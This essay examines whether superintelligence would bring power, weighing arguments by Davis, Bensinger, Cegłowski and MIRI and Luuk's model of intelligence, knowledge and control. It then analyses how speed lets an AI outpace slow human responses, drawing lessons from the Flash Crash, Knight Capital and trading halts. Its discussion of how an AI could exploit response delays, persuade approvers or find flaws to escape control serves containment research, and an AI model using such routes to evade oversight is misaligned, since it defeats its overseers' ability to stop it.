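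Constitutions divide authority for much the same reason that accountants do. A legislature makes the rules and a court interprets them, so someone who captures one can still be checked by the other. Kolt imagines one agent drafting legislation and another writing judgments, both built on the same base model. A bias in that model could enter the law and pass unnoticed in court. He adds that an AI with influence over the rules for its own conduct might weaken them, for example by drafting lenient regulations for cryptocurrencies that it aimed to trade.

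## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Walls, network isolation and legal limits restrict what an agent can do without making it less intelligent. If an agent could regain its power just by thinking hard enough, every restraint would be temporary, and a more intelligent agent would escape sooner. Many people who fear superintelligence assume something like this, but their critics reply that intelligence alone brings much less power.

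### Villagers, elephants and emus

Davis told AI Impacts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky seemed to believe that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He argued that if a genius from 2019 were put in a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him however intelligent and knowledgeable he was. They have spears and outnumber him, and he has no tools. He may know that penicillin cures infections, but he can't make any without equipment and helpers who understand him.

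The example is most convincing in the first few days. If the villagers let the newcomer live for ten years, he might show them how to keep their water clean and grow more food, and some of them might then fight to protect him. His knowledge could bring him power, but only with time and the villagers' cooperation, and they could withhold both.

Bostrom expected the gap between a superintelligence and people to be like the gap between a person and a mouse. In his review of Bostrom's book, Davis also asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, yet elephants don't control mice. Davis added that brains had grown enormously before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power.

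*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Davis confuses intelligence with brain size. The objection is fair because Davis himself wrote that nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across animals. Elephants may be only a little cleverer than mice in the ways that bring power. But the lack of a measure also weakens Bostrom's comparison, since nobody can say how much smarter than humans an AI would have to be before people were as helpless as mice.

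In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used cats to argue that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power. Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could have studied his cat for a whole career and still failed to persuade it to enter a carrier. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI on a server would at first have no body to act with. Albert Einstein could have picked his cat up, but he would have been using strength rather than intelligence, and the cat might well have escaped.

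Cegłowski's last example was the Australian army, which in the 1930s sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up. Cegłowski told the story partly as a joke, and the real campaign involved only a few soldiers and two machine guns. The government later paid bounties, and hunters killed tens of thousands of emus. The army's failure shows that a more intelligent side can lose when it tries briefly with the wrong method, but the emus never gained any power over the Australians, who could try again whenever they liked.

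### A traveller with modern equipment

Rob Bensinger replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published in 2015 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He thought that someone sent a thousand years into the past, with all the modern knowledge and technologies they wanted, could conceivably reach the highest levels of wealth and power. He also argued that an AI could be dangerous without being all-powerful, since humans have limited power too but still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

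The traveller is much better placed than Davis's genius because he can bring equipment. Someone who arrives with antibiotics and a rifle has power before he has taught anyone anything. The interviewer at AI Impacts remembered the example as a person who went back to Roman times and gained power just by knowing things, but a note in the transcript corrects this.

The traveller also needn't be cleverer than the people he meets. His case shows how much power knowledge and tools can bring, but to apply it to an AI, Bensinger must also claim that a machine could think fast enough to build up a similar lead in knowledge by itself. He allowed that thinking speed might not be the main limit. If a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, for example, the AI would have to wait for someone to build it, which would make the AI easier to monitor and regulate.

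The Spanish conquest of Mexico comes closer to Bensinger's story than most real events. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, but they also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting. There is no reason to think they were more intelligent than the Aztecs. A small group can therefore defeat a large society without being more intelligent, though Cortés could hardly have succeeded without local allies.

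MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered Cegłowski's animal examples one by one. An AI that needed to get a cat into a carrier could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. An AI with an internet connection could also trade shares, rent computers and employ people without a body. People are easier to influence than cats because they understand language and act on abstract reasons.

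This answers Cegłowski only if the AI has or can get a connection and the means to pay. Hawking could have hired help because he had money and a telephone. An isolated AI has neither, though it could still get help if it found willing messengers, as Guzmán did.

MIRI replied to the emu example that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed mosquitoes with an altered gene that makes males father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same. Over enough generations, this could leave too few females for the species to survive.

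This is good evidence that a cleverer species can become steadily more powerful, but it took people a very long time. Rats still live in every large city after thousands of years of human efforts to get rid of them. The human brain changed little over that period, so the gain in power came mainly from knowledge that people recorded, shared and improved. Intelligence was still necessary, because rats never kept such records.

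### One mind or a civilization

In most of these examples, the parties differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to intelligence. The examples also vary in whether the smarter party acts alone or has the support of a civilization.

| Example | What it compares | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Einstein and their cats | Individuals | The cleverer one may fail |
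| Elephant and mouse | Individuals | The larger brain brings no control |
| Genius in a Neolithic village | One individual and a small society | The society can kill him |
| Australian soldiers and emus | A small part of a civilization and a bird population | The soldiers fail, but people can try again |
| Traveller to the past | One individual with a later civilization's tools, and an earlier civilization | The traveller might become dominant |
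| Humans and other animals | A civilization and other species | Human control grows over many generations |

Lone geniuses do much worse in these examples than people with a civilization's knowledge and tools. Cegłowski made a similar point with *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways who can't build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. He said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. He concluded that intelligence belongs to a whole culture more than to any individual.

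MIRI thought this supported its own view, because a data centre could run a separate AI as capable as Einstein on every machine and share what each one learned with the rest. They would all start with humanity's accumulated knowledge, and adding another would mean copying a file. An AI could then be more like a town full of scientists than a castaway.

Copies of the AI would supply the missing scientists, but Intel's designers on the island also lack mines, factories and millions of other workers. An AI in a data centre doesn't need to rebuild these if it can buy from the existing economy. If it can't, even a thousand copies couldn't make a chip. So an AI's power depends heavily on its access to tools, money and people. Its keepers can control that access, whereas nobody could control the intelligence of the human species.

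### Intelligence, knowledge and control

The forum post that criticised Davis proposed to stop arguing about intelligence as a single quantity. It separated resources, such as money, hardware and knowledge, from abilities, such as planning and persuasion, and discussed which of them lead to which others. Hendrik Luuk, who works in machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, built a model on a similar distinction in the preprint *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026).

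Luuk splits an agent's competence (its ability to produce large effects) into three factors. Intelligence (*I*) is skill at choosing correct hypotheses, given the same starting knowledge. Knowledge (*K*) is what the agent can find out without doing experiments or gaining new access. Control (*C*) is the set of actions it can take, which depends on its permissions, tools and physical access. He scores each from 0 to 1 and writes competence as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*.

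The first term covers new discoveries, which need all three ingredients. The second covers known procedures. For example, someone with a recipe and a kitchen can bake a cake without inventing anything. The third covers control alone, and Luuk's example is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits a police state and does enormous harm without understanding much about it.

Suppose an agent scores 0.5 for intelligence, 0.4 for knowledge and 0.1 for control. Its competence is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.16. Doubling its intelligence raises the total to 0.18, while doubling its control raises it to 0.32. Doubling control always doubles competence, because control appears in every term. Competence can also be written as *C*(1 + *K* + *IK*), so even raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases competence by at most half.

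The formula can't prove that control matters more than intelligence, because Luuk built that assumption into it. He describes it as an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The formula also leaves open whether an agent can use its intelligence to gain more control, for instance by finding a flaw in software or persuading an official. Luuk counts any access gained this way as an increase in *C*, which is reasonable bookkeeping, but Davis and Bensinger disagree about how easily an agent could gain such access.

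It is easier to accept that knowledge limits what intelligence can do. Luuk asks why Archimedes, one of the greatest mathematicians, didn't discover relativity. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, and the measurements of light and planets that later physicists relied on. Developing these took other people centuries. Luuk argues that a superintelligence would also start with the knowledge of its time, and would have to wait for experiments to learn much more about the physical world.

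### How much faster is a better guesser?

Luuk uses the model to examine fast takeoff, and in particular the fear that a new superintelligence could cause a catastrophe within minutes or weeks. He divides the fear into conditions:

1. Somebody creates a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent already knows enough to cause a catastrophe, or it learns enough quickly.
3. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something that can cause one.
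4. Its knowledge and control together are enough for it to succeed.
5. It quickly uses them to do harm.

Together these conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, and the second and third depend on how quickly an agent can learn and gain control. To estimate how much intelligence would speed up learning, Luuk imagines an agent with a list of hypotheses, only some of which are fruitful. The agent picks one, tests it, and moves on to the next.

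He represents the agent's intelligence by *β*, the probability that it picks the most productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and finds a productive one with probability *r*, the share of hypotheses on the list that are productive. Its chance of success on each test is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

To compare a more intelligent agent, with skill *βh*, and a less intelligent one, with skill *βl*, Luuk divides one chance by the other. The result, *M*, is how many times sooner the first agent can expect to find its next productive hypothesis:

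*M* = [*βh* + (1 − *βh*)*r*] / [*βl* + (1 − *βl*)*r*]

Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a *β* of 0.9 and an ordinary one 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, *r* is 0.1. The superintelligent agent then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the ordinary agent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. On average, the superintelligent agent needs 1.1 tests per success and the ordinary agent needs 5.3, a speedup of about 4.8.

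If half the hypotheses are productive, the speedup falls to about 1.7, because guessing works nearly as well as skill. If only one in a hundred is productive, the speedup rises to about 8.3. As *r* approaches zero, the speedup approaches *βh*/*βl*, which is 9 for this pair. Luuk calls this ratio a ceiling on what intelligence can add, however difficult the task is.

### The simulations

Luuk then ran a simulation with 100 real hypotheses and, in most scenarios, several times as many useless ones. Some hypotheses became testable only after the agent had confirmed others, just as an engineer can't test a jet engine before anyone has made suitable metals. A discovery's value could also depend on which others the agent had made. Each test took 1 unit of time in digital work and 100 in physical work.

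Two scenarios also included chokepoints in front of ten hypotheses that many others depended on. An agent had to wait for authorization to test one of these ten, which made the test take 20 times as long in digital work and five times as long in physical work. Luuk ran each of the six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence and measured how long the agents took to make all the gains they could find.

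| Scenario | Ordinary agent (*β* = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (*β* = 0.9) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, three useless hypotheses added for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
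| Physical research with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The first two scenarios show why a large speedup need not mean fast progress. Adding useless hypotheses raised the speedup from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent took more than four times as long, even though the superintelligent agent also took slightly longer. In physical research, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units on average because it still had to carry out the necessary tests.

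In the simulation of digital research, chokepoints cut the superintelligent agent's speedup over the ordinary agent from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. The superintelligent agent took almost five times as long with them, and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But the ordinary agent lost more time in absolute terms, about 56 units compared with 41. Even with chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finished sooner than the ordinary agent did without them.

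The results also fit awkwardly with the paper's title, because limiting intelligence delayed research more than adding chokepoints did. Reducing *β* from 0.9 to 0.1 slowed digital research by a factor of 8.6, while adding chokepoints slowed it by a factor of 4.9. For physical research, the factors were 8.9 and 1.9. Luuk replies that if takeoff is fast, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and that if it is slow, limits on control and knowledge have time to work too. He adds that customers want intelligent systems, and that a much less intelligent one can still do harm if it has a recipe and enough control.

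### Where the ceiling comes from

*β* is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and no agent can be more than ten times as fast as an ordinary agent with a *β* of 0.1. Luuk chose that 0.1 and didn't derive it from measurements of people. If people pick the right hypothesis by skill only once in a thousand attempts, the limit is 1,000 times as fast. Luuk's own comparison between a superintelligent agent and one that guesses almost entirely at random has that limit, and the speedup in physical research reached 82.

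The model also keeps each agent's *β* the same for easy and hard problems. In chess, a beginner and a grandmaster can both find checkmate in one move, but the beginner has almost no chance of finding a deep combination. If human skill falls faster than an AI's as problems get harder, the ratio between them grows and the ceiling rises.

A deeper limitation is that all the agents in the simulation eventually make about the same gains. Luuk treats intelligence as a way to save time, much as Davis treated faster hardware, and the right answer is always on the list. But a chimpanzee won't invent a rifle however long it has to test its ideas, because a rifle isn't among them. The model can't measure how much power an AI would gain from ideas that people would never have.

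Luuk acknowledges several of these limits. He writes that real intelligence includes planning ahead and using one result to judge other hypotheses, though he expects these to add little to an agent that already chooses almost perfectly. He says his strongest assumption is that intelligence can't shorten a test. A clever researcher might build a better instrument or design an experiment that settles several questions at once. Luuk answers that the new method would need testing too, but he accepts that it could make later tests much quicker and that the simulation omits this.

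### Testing many things at once

In the simulation the agent tests one hypothesis at a time, whereas real laboratories run many experiments in parallel. The superintelligent agent spends 979 units on physical research, which amounts to about ten tests. Having ten laboratories could cut this to about 100 units if the tests were independent, but would save no time if each test depended on the result of the last.

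Luuk makes this distinction himself. More laboratories allow more experiments but can't shorten one that has to run for years, such as a trial of a drug's long-term effects. Laboratories also cost money and need permission, so the people who control an AI's resources can limit how many it uses.

Parallel testing would help the ordinary agent too. With a laboratory for every available hypothesis, it would hardly need to choose between them, so it could almost keep up with the superintelligent agent. The speedup from intelligence, *M*, would shrink even as everybody's research went faster. A small *M* therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because people trying to contain an AI have to respond within the time the AI actually takes, however long a less intelligent one would have needed.

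*Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay defending a recent book on the dangers of AI, argues that catastrophe is still the most likely outcome even if AI improves relatively slowly. If Luuk's argument about experiments is right, people would have months or years to act, but the argument doesn't show that they would use that time well.

### Can the agent avoid the chokepoint?

An agent in the simulation can put off a chokepoint until it has tried every easier option, but it can't forge an approval, deceive the person who gives it, or find another route to the same discovery. The simulation therefore measures the effect of chokepoints when they work, not how often a superintelligence would get round them.

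In other ways the simulation makes chokepoints look weaker than they might be. Approval always comes after a delay, whereas a real committee can refuse. The delay is also short. If a digital test took one second, authorization would take 20 seconds, which is faster than almost any committee decides. If each chokepoint took a day instead, both agents would spend nearly all their time waiting, and most of the speedup would disappear.

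Luuk considers the objection that every complex system has some flaw that leads to critical controls, and that a superintelligence will find it. If this were true, he writes, restricting control would be futile, and people could rely only on giving the AI safe goals. He denies that superintelligence alone makes the objection true. The AI would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before the defenders responded. Whether it could depends on how the particular system is built.

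This answer is reasonable, but it makes the question one of engineering rather than intelligence, and the frequent breaches of ordinary software are a reason for concern. Luuk similarly would counter persuasion by dividing authority so that an agent gains nothing critical by winning over one person. That helps only if every route to the critical action requires a second person's approval.

### Work that is entirely digital

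Luuk concedes that his argument is weakest for purely digital work, where an agent can test an idea as fast as a computer can run it. In the simulation, the superintelligent agent took 10.5 units for digital research without chokepoints and 979 for physical research. An agent looking for a flaw in a program doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or metal to cool. If it can then move money or change a data centre's settings with only a password, it may finish before anyone responds.

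Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", so that important digital actions require a physical step. For example, a bank could hold large transfers until two employees had each turned a key. An agent could prepare the transfer in a millisecond, but it would still have to wait for both employees. Luuk expects companies to resist such delays because they want agents that can do many things without waiting for approval.

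## Speed of action

An AI no cleverer than its guards might still get past them by being faster. Davis thought that speed mattered little, writing in his review of Bostrom's book that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

He is right that the two machines can eventually work out the same things. If both are looking for the same proof, both will find it, and the mathematicians who want it may not mind waiting. Guards and prisoners can't wait, because each is trying to act before the other. Suppose a watchman passes a safe every two hours, and one burglar needs ten hours to open it while another needs one. Both could open it if left alone, but only the faster burglar can finish between the watchman's rounds.

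Speed of action depends on how fast an AI thinks, how many actions it takes in an hour, and how long it has to wait for the outside world to respond. A system can be fast in one of these respects and slow in another. A chess program may think for a minute about a single move, while a faulty alarm that does no thinking can send a thousand text messages in the same time.

### A mind in fast motion

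Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a human brain simulated on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

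The outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. He exaggerates a little, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times human speed. The replacement would arrive no faster than usual, so next-day delivery would feel like a wait of 27 years. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to this part of the book, mentions that a fast mind might partly avoid such waits by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

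Bensinger's reply to Davis for MIRI used the larger figure, a million times the speed of human thought. At that speed, an AI would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years' worth in three months. Bensinger took the figure from Bostrom, who argued that physics allows at least that much, since light travels over a million times faster than nerve signals and transistors switch over a million times as often as neurons fire.

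These comparisons are between components, and a mind needs many components to produce one thought. The transistors in a modern chip switch billions of times a second, but a current AI model needs billions of calculations for each small piece of text it writes. It therefore writes tens or hundreds of pieces a second, which is fast, but far less than a million times as fast as a person.

Yudkowsky took the idea further in his story *That Alien Message*, in which humans are the fast minds and slow-witted aliens are their keepers. The humans escape the aliens' control in three days of alien time, or half a billion years for the humans, and the aliens never suspect anything. The humans are therefore about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. That is 60,000 times Bostrom's larger figure, so the story is no guide to what any real machine could do. But it is a good reply to Davis, because the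 aliens lose within what they would consider a short time. It also shows how long a fast mind has to wait for a slow one. The humans wait a million years for the aliens to explain how to send a reply, which takes the aliens about nine minutes.

### How much time a slow response gives away

While people are noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it, a fast AI can go on thinking. The time it gains is easy to calculate:

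thinking time gained = speed ratio × response time

The speed ratio is how many times faster than a person the AI thinks. Suppose the ratio is 50, and an AI starts to misbehave at 8 p.m. on Friday, after the last engineer has gone home. Nobody looks at it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours later. By then it has done as much thinking as a person would in 50 × 60 = 3,000 hours, or 125 days without a break. An employee working 40 hours a week would need nearly a year and a half to work that many hours.

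| Response time | AI thinks 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | About 4 hours | About 3.5 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | About 2 days | About 6 weeks |
| 60 hours | 25 days | 125 days | Nearly 7 years |

People usually have more control over the response time than over the speed ratio. Adding a night shift that cut the response time from 60 hours to one would reduce the AI's gain as much as slowing the AI from 50 times human speed to slightly below human speed. But the night shift helps only if it has the authority to act. If the engineer on duty has to reach a director who is asleep, the response time includes the hours until the director wakes up.

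Organisations tend to be slower than the people in them, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, except where they have planned their response in advance. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can step in immediately because the company has already worked out the procedures that put him there, which may have taken months or years.

Some defences work without having to respond to an attack. Bensinger, paraphrasing Davis, remarked that squirrels are much faster than turtles but have no decisive advantage over them. A turtle's shell is already in place when the squirrel arrives, so the turtle's slow reactions don't matter. Prison walls and strong encryption protect in the same way, unlike a guard who must first notice something.

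### When the world makes a machine wait

Few tasks consist only of thinking. Suppose each step of a task needs *h* minutes of human thought, followed by *w* minutes of waiting for a delivery, a test result or a signature, for example. A person takes *h* + *w* minutes per step. An AI that thinks *S* times as fast takes *h*/*S* + *w*, so its overall speedup is (*h* + *w*) / (*h*/*S* + *w*). If each step needs ten minutes of human thought and the AI thinks 50 times as fast, the speedup falls quickly as the wait grows.

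| Wait after each step | How many times sooner the AI finishes |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 1 minute | 9.2 |
| 10 minutes | 2.0 |
| 1 hour | 1.2 |
| 1 day | 1.01 |

If each step takes a person ten minutes of thought and ten minutes of waiting, even an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need half the time a person does. Chokepoints are designed to create such waits. In Luuk's simulation, authorizations cut the superintelligent agent's advantage in digital research by about two thirds by adding these delays.

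Delaying an AI's actions doesn't stop it from thinking. If an approval takes a day, an AI that thinks at 50 times human speed has the equivalent of 50 days to plan its next step or work on its message to the approver. Operators can prevent this by pausing the program until the approval arrives, but most have little reason to, because they want the AI to do other work while it waits.

### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

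Fast machines have competed with people and with each other in financial markets for many years. Most are simple programs that follow fixed rules, so markets show what speed can do without much intelligence.

Even a very small lead in time can be valuable. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied trading in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. They looked separately at high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold most positions only briefly. On three ordinary days in May 2010, when these firms bought more than they sold in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. This fits the theory that fast traders accept an offer at an old price before the slower trader who made it can change it. The slower trader would have reached the same conclusion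 a moment later, after the offer had been taken.

The next day, 6 May, prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an event now known as the Flash Crash. The CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares, described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which Kirilenko and colleagues quote. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The group set it to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program therefore sold faster as trading increased, even if much of that trading was other programs passing the same contracts back and forth. The group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

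The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45 and 28 seconds, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trades for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still place, change and cancel orders, and the exchange held a short auction to set a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

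The five-second pause was too short for anyone to find the cause of the crash. It probably helped because buyers, many of them also using programs, could place new orders while nothing was being sold. High-frequency traders could not have stopped the fall just by being fast, because they and the other accounts that normally bridge gaps between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

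The safeguard stopped only the E-mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08, 36 minutes after the fund group started its program, and the exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. American prosecutors took much longer to act. According to Encyclopedia.pub, they charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao in April 2015, accusing him of manipulating the E-mini market with thousands of orders placed shortly before the crash.

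### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software malfunctioned on the morning of 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the SEC, the share regulator, traces the problem to a technician who installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched that function on, so customers' orders activated it on that server.

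The old function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but programmers had moved the code that kept count in 2005 and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $6.65 billion of positions it didn't want and lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

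An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened at 9:30, the first at about 8:01. But the firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and Knight stopped sending orders only after about 45 minutes. Disconnecting the system before investigating could have ended the losses much sooner.

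An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a limit of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the trading. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they would have reached $2 million in less than a second. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

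The writer Piero Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, argued that speed is the real danger from machines. He expected trouble from programs that are far less intelligent than people but run so fast that nobody can check what they do when thousands of them interact. Knight's losses fit that description well. Scaruffi proposed a speed limit for algorithms that only the "cops", the programs that stop others from causing problems, could exceed.

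### Making machines wait

Stock exchanges use a similar method. They let trading programs run at full speed until prices move too far, then halt trading long enough for people to look at what is happening. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a simple version that the SEC approved in June 2010, a month after the Flash Crash. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes.

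The exchanges proposed a replacement in April 2011, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The replacement, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, also blocks trades at extreme prices before they happen. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019. The exchanges' own account, the LULD Plan, sets out how it works:

1. A computer calculates the average price of each share over the previous five minutes.
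2. It sets a price band around that average. For most of the day, the band is 5 per cent either way for shares in large companies that cost more than $3, and 10 per cent for most others. If the average is $25 and the band is 5 per cent, trades may take place only between $23.75 and $26.25.
3. If the lowest price any seller will accept falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest price any buyer will pay rises to the top, the share enters a "limit state".
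4. Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders at that price. If they do, normal trading resumes.
5. If they don't, the share's main exchange stops all trading in it for five minutes.
6. The exchange may extend the pause by another five minutes before trading resumes.

The 15 seconds let programs sort out a brief disturbance by themselves, and the five minutes give people time to look for news or ring a client. This arrangement is close to Scaruffi's, since a fast program enforces the limit on all the others. The enforcing program can be very simple because it only has to compare a price with a number, and even a much cleverer trading program would still have to stop at the band.

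The exchanges also changed the rules for halting the whole market, which had not halted trading on 6 May 2010. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), by the American stock exchange IEX, reports a consensus that a halt that day would have been better. The exchanges therefore lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500, the index that the E-mini follows. According to the legal site JD Supra, a fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. There are further thresholds at 13 per cent and at 20 per cent, which ends trading for the day.

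### Do the pauses work?

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, when investors were selling shares because of the coronavirus pandemic. In an industry study, the MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also found that prices on average became steadier and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. However, the gap between buying and selling prices widened afterwards, according to Investment Executive's report on the same research.

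Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold for a halt, which is consistent with this effect. The WFE found instead that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. But the WFE represents exchanges, which designed the halts and have an interest in defending them, so its findings need independent confirmation. Four halts in one month are also a small sample, and nobody knows what prices would have done without them.

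The evidence on single-share pauses is mixed too. SEC staff documented many limit states and pauses, so the mechanism operates regularly. But on 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings, and Encyclopedia.pub describes the rules adopted after 2010 as inadequate to protect investors that day. Pauses can contribute to such gaps, because traders can't easily value a fund while some of the shares it holds aren't trading.

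Price limits can also miss a fault like Knight's. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent during those 45 minutes, but a stock can drift that far without moving 10 per cent in any five-minute period. A limit on Knight's positions would have caught the fault directly.

Exchanges have advantages that the people containing an AI may lack. They can measure a sudden price change exactly, every trade has to pass through a system that the exchange can halt, and they can often cancel an absurd trade afterward. An agent with access to email and company files might do harm that doesn't show up in any single number, and nobody can undo the release of a secret. Similar halts for an AI should therefore work best on actions that people can count and route through one place, such as payments, deletions and new connections to outside machines.

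A five-minute pause also helps people less against a fast thinker than against a fast but simple program. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could fit about four hours' worth of human thinking into the pause, unless the pause stopped the AI as well as its actions.

### How fast AI is now

Companies that run large AI models commonly deliver roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second to each user. A token is a small piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 4,500 words a minute. That is about 120 times the human pace of roughly 37 words a minute to which Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI.

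Comparing writing speeds probably overstates how much faster a model thinks than a person. Current models often write long working notes before they act, and a model that needs 6,000 tokens of notes to choose an action takes a minute to do so. People also do much of their thinking without writing anything. The ratio of 50 in the earlier examples is therefore plausible for some office work but isn't a measurement, and the true ratio varies from task to task. Programming agents often have to wait for other software to run their tests, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait.

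Evaluators often describe a task by how long it takes a skilled person, which readers can easily mistake for how long the AI took. An AI that completes an "eight-hour task" might have needed ten minutes or two days.

Even at today's speeds, people can't follow everything an agent writes. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so would need nearly 19 hours to read what an agent writes in one hour at 100 tokens a second. Checking only the agent's actions is easier, but if each check takes 30 seconds, an agent that acts every ten seconds would still need three reviewers, and one that acts every second would need thirty.

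An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gives some idea of how long a response can take. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 AI agents took part between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. An agent that ran throughout those nine days at 50 times human speed would have the equivalent of 450 days to think, though nobody has established that these agents worked at that speed or for that long.

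Seven hundred agents don't think 700 times as fast as one. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching the internet for a fact. One person working at ten times normal speed would finish ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would finish only a little sooner. Many agents can still take far more actions in an hour than one can, and people have to stop every agent. A prison officer who finds an empty cell knows straight away which prisoner is missing and who was responsible for him, but OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to establish that the agents were its own. An automatic halt could act within seconds, as the one in Chicago did, but someone would have to decide in advance what should trigger it.

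## Speed of reproduction

Davis worried more about a machine that could copy itself than about one that merely ran faster, in which he saw little danger. He told AI Impacts that it would be foolish to build robots that reproduce cheaply, for the same reason that people should be careful about introducing new species. Even an unintelligent device becomes a nuisance if it reproduces and has no predators, as rabbits did in Australia. Davis thought that superintelligence would probably make such a device harder to build, and that a cheap, simple one could make up for its poor chances of survival by multiplying quickly.

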